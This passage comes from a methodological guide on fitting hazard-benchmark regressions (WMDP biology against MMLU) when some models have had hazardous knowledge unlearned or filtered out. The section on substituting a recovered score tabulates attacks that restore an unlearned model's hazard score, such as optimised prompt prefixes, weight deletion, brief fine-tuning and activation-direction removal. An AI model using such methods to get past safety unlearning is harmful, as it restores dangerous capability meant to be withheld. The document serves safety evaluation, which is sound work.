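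In the example, *b* is 0.85 and the three values of *γ* are −32.2, −37.9 and −44.2, with standard errors of 3.5, 2.8 and 2.9. Fitting a line to three ordinary models leaves only one degree of freedom, so a shortfall has to exceed 12.7 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. RMU's effect on Zephyr is large, a 32-point shortfall, but at 9.3 standard errors it is not significant with so few models.

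Indicators have an advantage over silent exclusion because the results then list every suppressed model with its shortfall and a standard error. But they also fit the suppressed models perfectly, which inflates the reported R², the share of variance the regression explains. R² is 0.998 with the indicators and 0.93 for the parents alone, and only the lower figure measures how well capability predicts hazard.

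Excluding suppressed models from the fit fails when one of them isn't labelled as suppressed. An analyst who excluded the unlearned Zephyr and Mixtral but did not recognise that Yi-34B was also unlearned would get the slope of −0.29 shown in the table, and Yi's residual would be −29 instead of −44.

She and Owen also developed a method that needs no labels. It gives every model its own indicator and adds a penalty that keeps most of the indicators' coefficients, *γ*, at zero. Without the penalty, the regression would have more coefficients than data points. The type of penalty matters a great deal. On a standard set of 75 artificial cases with ten planted outliers, a common penalty based on the absolute size of each *γ* missed all ten and flagged four sound cases instead. A rule that either keeps a coefficient at full size or sets it to zero flagged the ten outliers and no other cases.

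This method still selects models by their residuals, so it should not be used to decide which ones to exclude. It is better for choosing which models' documentation to read more closely. It also assumes that outliers are rare, which would be wrong if most developers filter their data.

### One indicator for all suppressed models

A regression with many suppressed models needs many separate indicators, so it is tempting to use one for the whole group:

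*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b* · *x*ᵢ + *δ* · *S*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

*S* is 1 for a suppressed model and 0 for any other, and *δ* is the average effect of suppression. In the example, *δ* is −38.7, which is reasonable. But the slope is only 0.47, a little over half the parents' slope. The usual measure of fit, R², is 0.98, so it doesn't reveal this problem.

The equation assumes that suppression lowers every score by the same number of points, which would put the suppressed models on a line parallel to the parents'. But RMU lowered all three models to between 30.7% and 34.0%, close to chance. Yi-34B scored 11.6 points higher than Zephyr before unlearning and half a point lower afterwards. A single slope fitted to both groups therefore falls between the parents' rising slope and the suppressed models' flat one.

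The unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which was not in the fit, scored 44.9% on MMLU and 52.8% on the biology test. For that MMLU score, the parents' line predicts 53.1% on the biology test, while the common-slope line predicts 61.3%, which is 8.5 points too high.

It is more realistic to assume that suppression removes a share *q* of the above-chance score:

suppressed score = 25 + (1 − *q*) · (*a* + *b* · *x* − 25)

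The slope for suppressed models is then (1 − *q*) · *b*, and the shortfall is *q* · (*a* + *b* · *x* − 25), which grows with capability. RMU removed 82% to 89% of the three parents' above-chance scores. With *q* at 0.85, the formula predicts a slope of 0.13 for the unlearned models. The actual slope is 0.03, which is as close a match as can be expected from three points.

A linear regression can allow for this by giving the suppressed models their own slope:

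*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b* · *x*ᵢ + *δ* · *S*ᵢ + *η* · *S*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ

Now *b* is 0.85, the same as with exclusion, and the slope for unlearned models is *b* + *η* = 0.03. In this fit, *δ* measures the distance between the two lines at an MMLU score of zero, far below any model's score, so its estimate of +15.0 doesn't mean that unlearning made models more hazardous. If the parents' average of 66.3 is subtracted from every MMLU score before fitting, *δ* measures the distance at that average, in the middle of the data, and its estimate becomes −39.3.

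A separate slope describes a group well only if its members were treated similarly. A single line fitted to both RMU and filtered models would mostly reflect which method the larger models received. Each method therefore needs its own indicator and slope, and at least three models, because a line can always fit two perfectly.

#### Filtered models

Filtered models also need their own slope, because their scores seem to rise more slowly with scale than those of ordinary models. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so we can't estimate that slope from their results. Their weakly filtered model lies 11.8 points below the parents' line at an MMLU score of 44.8%. As a rough calculation, suppose filtered models gained 36% as much as ordinary ones, as Maiwald and colleagues found for protein models. A filtered model with an MMLU score of 70% would then score about 49% on the biology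 test, 25 points below the line. A shared indicator estimated from the smaller model would put it only 12 points below, because it shifts all filtered models by the same amount.

The 36% comes from a different kind of model and a different measure of size, so the 25 points are only an illustration. But the direction matters for policy, because results from small filtered models may understate what filtering does to large ones.

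### Robust regression

Robust regression limits the influence of distant points automatically, so the analyst doesn't have to label any model. Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that can move the fitted line without limit if someone replaces it with arbitrary values. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) gives the breakdown point of ordinary least squares as 1/*n*, because one sufficiently wild point is enough. The highest value that any standard type of regression can reach is

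(⌊(*n* − *p*)/2⌋ + 1) / *n*

where *p* is the number of fitted coefficients and the half-brackets mean rounding down. This is about 50%. Once half the points are bad, no method can tell which half to trust.

The Theil–Sen estimator, one of the simplest robust methods, takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. Its breakdown point in large samples is 29.3%. A pair gives a sound slope only if both of its points are sound, so if a share *e* of the points is bad, the share of sound pairs is (1 − *e*)². The median is safe as long as this share stays above one half, so the limit is *e* = 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293.

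With the three parents and the unlearned Yi-34B, the six slopes are −18.4, −2.6, 0.11, 0.80, 1.1 and 22.3. Their median, halfway between the third and fourth, is 0.46. That is much better than the −0.29 from least squares, but far below the 0.80 from Theil–Sen on the parents alone.

One outlier among four models is 25%, below Theil–Sen's breakdown point of 29.3%, but in so small a sample the unlearned model is in three of the six pairs, or half. Even in a large sample, staying below the breakdown point only limits how far outliers can move the line, so they can still bias it. With all six models, Theil–Sen gives 0.80 again, but only by luck, because 12 of the 15 pairs include at least one unlearned model.

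Least trimmed squares has a breakdown point near 50%. It fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared residuals over a fixed number of the best-fitting points and ignores the rest. Keeping three of the four models, it selects the parents and recovers their slope of 0.85. When it keeps four of all six models, it selects the parents and the unlearned Zephyr, and the slope rises to 2.1. Half of those six models are unlearned, which is more than any robust method can tolerate.

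*Robust Linear Regression* (2014) notes that least trimmed squares and similar methods have a high breakdown point but low efficiency, so they need more data for the same precision. This is a drawback for hazard regressions, which often have only a few dozen models. Huber's M-estimator, a popular compromise that reduces the weight of large residuals, is not a safe alternative. She and Owen give its breakdown point as zero and note that it performs poorly even with outliers of moderate leverage.

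Robust methods are still useful for checking labels. The unlearned Yi-34B falls 41 points below the Theil–Sen line through the four models, close to the 44-point gap found with exclusion, even though the Theil–Sen slope is wrong. If a robust fit and a fit with documented exclusions disagree, the analyst may have missed a suppressed model.

### Substituting a recovered score

An analyst who wants to know what an attacker could get from a model's weights can replace its measured score with the score it reaches after someone has tried to restore its knowledge:

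*y*ᵢ* = score of model *i* after the attempt

Łucki and colleagues provide several candidate hazard scores for the unlearned Zephyr. The line fitted to the parent models predicts 63.4% for this model, and the table shows the residual each candidate would have from that line.

| Attempt to restore the knowledge | Biology hazard score | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | −33.5 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | −9.5 |
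| Deleting 0.9% of the weights | 54.0 | −9.4 |
| Training on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | −1.8 |
| Training on five examples from the forget set | 62.4 | −1.0 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | +1.3 |

After training on ten harmless examples, the model is almost on the line. But its residual varies by almost 11 points depending on the method, so the analyst should choose the method before seeing the results. The search for the prompt prefix also used six of WMDP's own questions, so that method is hard to compare with the others.

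These scores come from Łucki and colleagues' test run, while the line was fitted to Li and colleagues' scores. The original Zephyr scored 64.4% in the first run and 63.7% in the second. The recovered model scored 2.8 points below the original in the first run. To allow for the difference between runs, an analyst can subtract those 2.8 points from 63.7%, which gives 60.9% and changes the residual from −1.8 to −2.5.

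Adding the recovered score of 61.6% to the regression with the three parents gives a slope of 0.92. The line is steeper because Zephyr now counts twice, once as itself and once as a slightly lower copy at the same end of the scale. The fourth model therefore adds hardly any information. If the parent is in the sample, it is better to compare the recovered model with the line than to include it in the fit.

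A residual of about −2 shows that most of the shortfall has gone, but its exact size means little because the ordinary models have not had the same training.

### Comparing each model with its parent

To measure only the effect of suppression, an analyst can avoid the line altogether and subtract the score of the parent or unfiltered twin:

difference = *y*(suppressed) − *y*(parent)

This works as long as suppression leaves general capability alone. If it doesn't, some of the drop is the ordinary result of having a weaker model, and the analyst has to subtract that part:

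adjusted difference = [*y*(suppressed) − *y*(parent)] − *b* · [*x*(suppressed) − *x*(parent)]

The adjustment reintroduces the slope *b*, but *b* has little effect when *x* has barely changed. The table uses the parents' slope of 0.85.

| Suppressed model | Change in MMLU | Difference in hazard score | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | −1.0 | −32.5 | −31.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | −1.1 | −40.8 | −39.9 |
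| Yi-34B after RMU | −2.0 | −44.6 | −42.9 |
| Zephyr-7B after SSD | −17.4 | −13.5 | +1.3 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | −1.7 | −12.9 | −11.4 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, weak filter | −0.1 | −11.6 | −11.5 |

SSD, the weight-shrinking method that damaged Zephyr's general ability, appears to lower the hazard score by 13.5 points, but adjusting for general capability removes the whole reduction. The strong filter looks slightly more effective than the weak one before adjustment and equally effective afterward. The adjustment may overcorrect for the strong filter, since part of that filter's MMLU loss was probably in biology, and a cleaned index would leave a smaller loss to adjust for.

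Comparing a pair of models can also reveal effects that a regression would miss, because the comparison avoids the scatter between model families. With 1,273 questions, the sampling error of a difference between two scores near 50% is about ±4 points, and usually less when both models answer the same questions. The filters' effects of 12 to 13 points are much larger. This margin accounts only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs.

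The mean difference across the three pairs of RMU models and their parents is −39.3, with a 95% interval from −55 to −24. The interval is wide partly because stronger parents started with higher scores, which left more for RMU to remove. Averaging the share of the above-chance score that RMU removed instead gives 85%, with an interval from 76% to 93%.

Paired differences don't measure how hazard rises with capability among ordinary models, and they can be computed only for a model with a parent or twin, which most filtered models lack.

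### Models from the same family

Ordinary standard errors assume that each model's error is independent of the others'. A parent model and its unlearned version break this assumption, since RMU changes only three layers. If Zephyr is unusually good at multiple-choice questions for its size, its unlearned version may be too.

If the errors within each pair have correlation *ρ*, an average over *n* models is about as precise as an average over this many independent ones:

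effective number = *n* / (1 + *ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.5, the six models provide as much information as four independent ones. Excluding the unlearned versions removes this problem, but many samples also contain several fine-tuned versions of one base model. Even the three parent models are not fully independent, because Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and the company that made Mistral 7B also made Mixtral.

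With enough families, the analyst can add a term *u* that all members of a family share:

*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b* · *x*ᵢ + *δ* · *S*ᵢ + *u*(family of *i*) + *ε*ᵢ

Treating the values of *u* as random draws makes this a mixed model. *Simple robust genomic prediction and outlier detection for a multi-environmental field trial* (2018) adds an indicator for one suspected outlier at a time to a model of this kind for crop trials. If the variances are known, a single fit without indicators is enough to test every observation. The same method should work for language models, testing a model's shortfall after allowing for what its relatives have in common.

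Three families are far too few to estimate how much *u* varies. Keeping one unmodified model from each family is simpler in a small sample. Another option is to resample whole families many times, refit the line each time and use the spread of the slopes as the margin of error.

A family term can't correct a wrong slope. In the common-slope fit above, Zephyr lies 3.7 points below its line, and its unlearned version lies 2.9 points above its own. A family term would shift both lines in the same direction, bringing one closer to its model and moving the other further away.

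### Testing the effect of undisclosed filtering

All these methods except robust regression and She and Owen's penalised version depend on knowing which models are suppressed. For many commercial models, nobody outside the company knows. The analyst can still refit the line under different assumptions about which models are suppressed and see how much it changes.

GPT-4, for example, scored 83.4% on MMLU and 82.2% on the biology questions when Li and colleagues tested it by hand with the same prompt. The line fitted to the parent models predicts 85.8%, so GPT-4 falls 3.6 points short. This could be because OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data, or because the relationship flattens as scores approach 100%. The table compares three assumptions. The third adds 2.9 points to GPT-4's score, the drop that filtering caused in Anthropic's experiment.

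| Assumption about GPT-4 | Slope | Prediction for an MMLU score of 90% | Residual of unlearned Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, so included | 0.71 | 87.8 | −43.3 |
| Suppressed, so left out | 0.85 | 91.5 | −44.2 |
| Filtered, with 2.9 points added back | 0.82 | 90.7 | −44.0 |

The estimate of what RMU did to Yi-34B changes by less than a point, so it depends little on GPT-4's history. The forecast for a stronger model changes by almost four points. An analyst could therefore report the estimate with some confidence but should give the forecast as a range.

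Ten models of unknown history can be labeled as suppressed or not in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and a computer can fit all of them in moments. Many of these combinations are implausible because a company that filters one model's data will often filter the next one's too, so it makes more sense to give each developer's models of the same generation the same label. The analyst should then report the full range of results rather than pick the labels that give the tightest fit, which would amount to excluding models by their residuals.

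To overturn the conclusion, hidden filtering would have to have lowered GPT-4's score by 3.6 points, which is how far GPT-4 falls below the parents' line. That drop is close to the effect Anthropic measured, so filtering is a plausible explanation, but so is a curve that flattens near the top.

### What to report

A reader can judge a hazard regression only if the write-up shows how the analyst treated the suppressed models. It should include:

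- The question that the regression is meant to answer, and two fits, one with every model and one with only the unmodified models. Each needs its slope, intercept, typical residual, correlation and number of models. Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability, and in the example that correlation is either 0.97 or 0.25.
- A list of the treated models, with the method, the document that describes it and the date. Models of unknown history belong in a separate list, along with the range of results under different assumptions about them.
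- The benchmarks in the capability index and any subjects the analyst removed.
- The difference between each suppressed model and its parent or twin, where one exists.
- The exact version of the hazard test. O'Brien and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on WMDP's full biology part, 64.6% without the questions that models can answer from the choices alone, and 46.3% when the choices are hidden. A regression that mixed these versions could create outliers larger than the effect of a filter.
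- The scoring of refusals, meaning whether the analyst counted them as errors, dropped them or avoided them by reading answers from probabilities.
- The retraining budget behind any recovered score, including the text, the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate, and whether every model got the same training. O'Brien and colleagues compared their own retraining with that in ten earlier papers. The longest runs ranged from 8 steps to 10,000, and the largest batches from 1 example to 128, so the statement that a model resisted retraining means little without these numbers.
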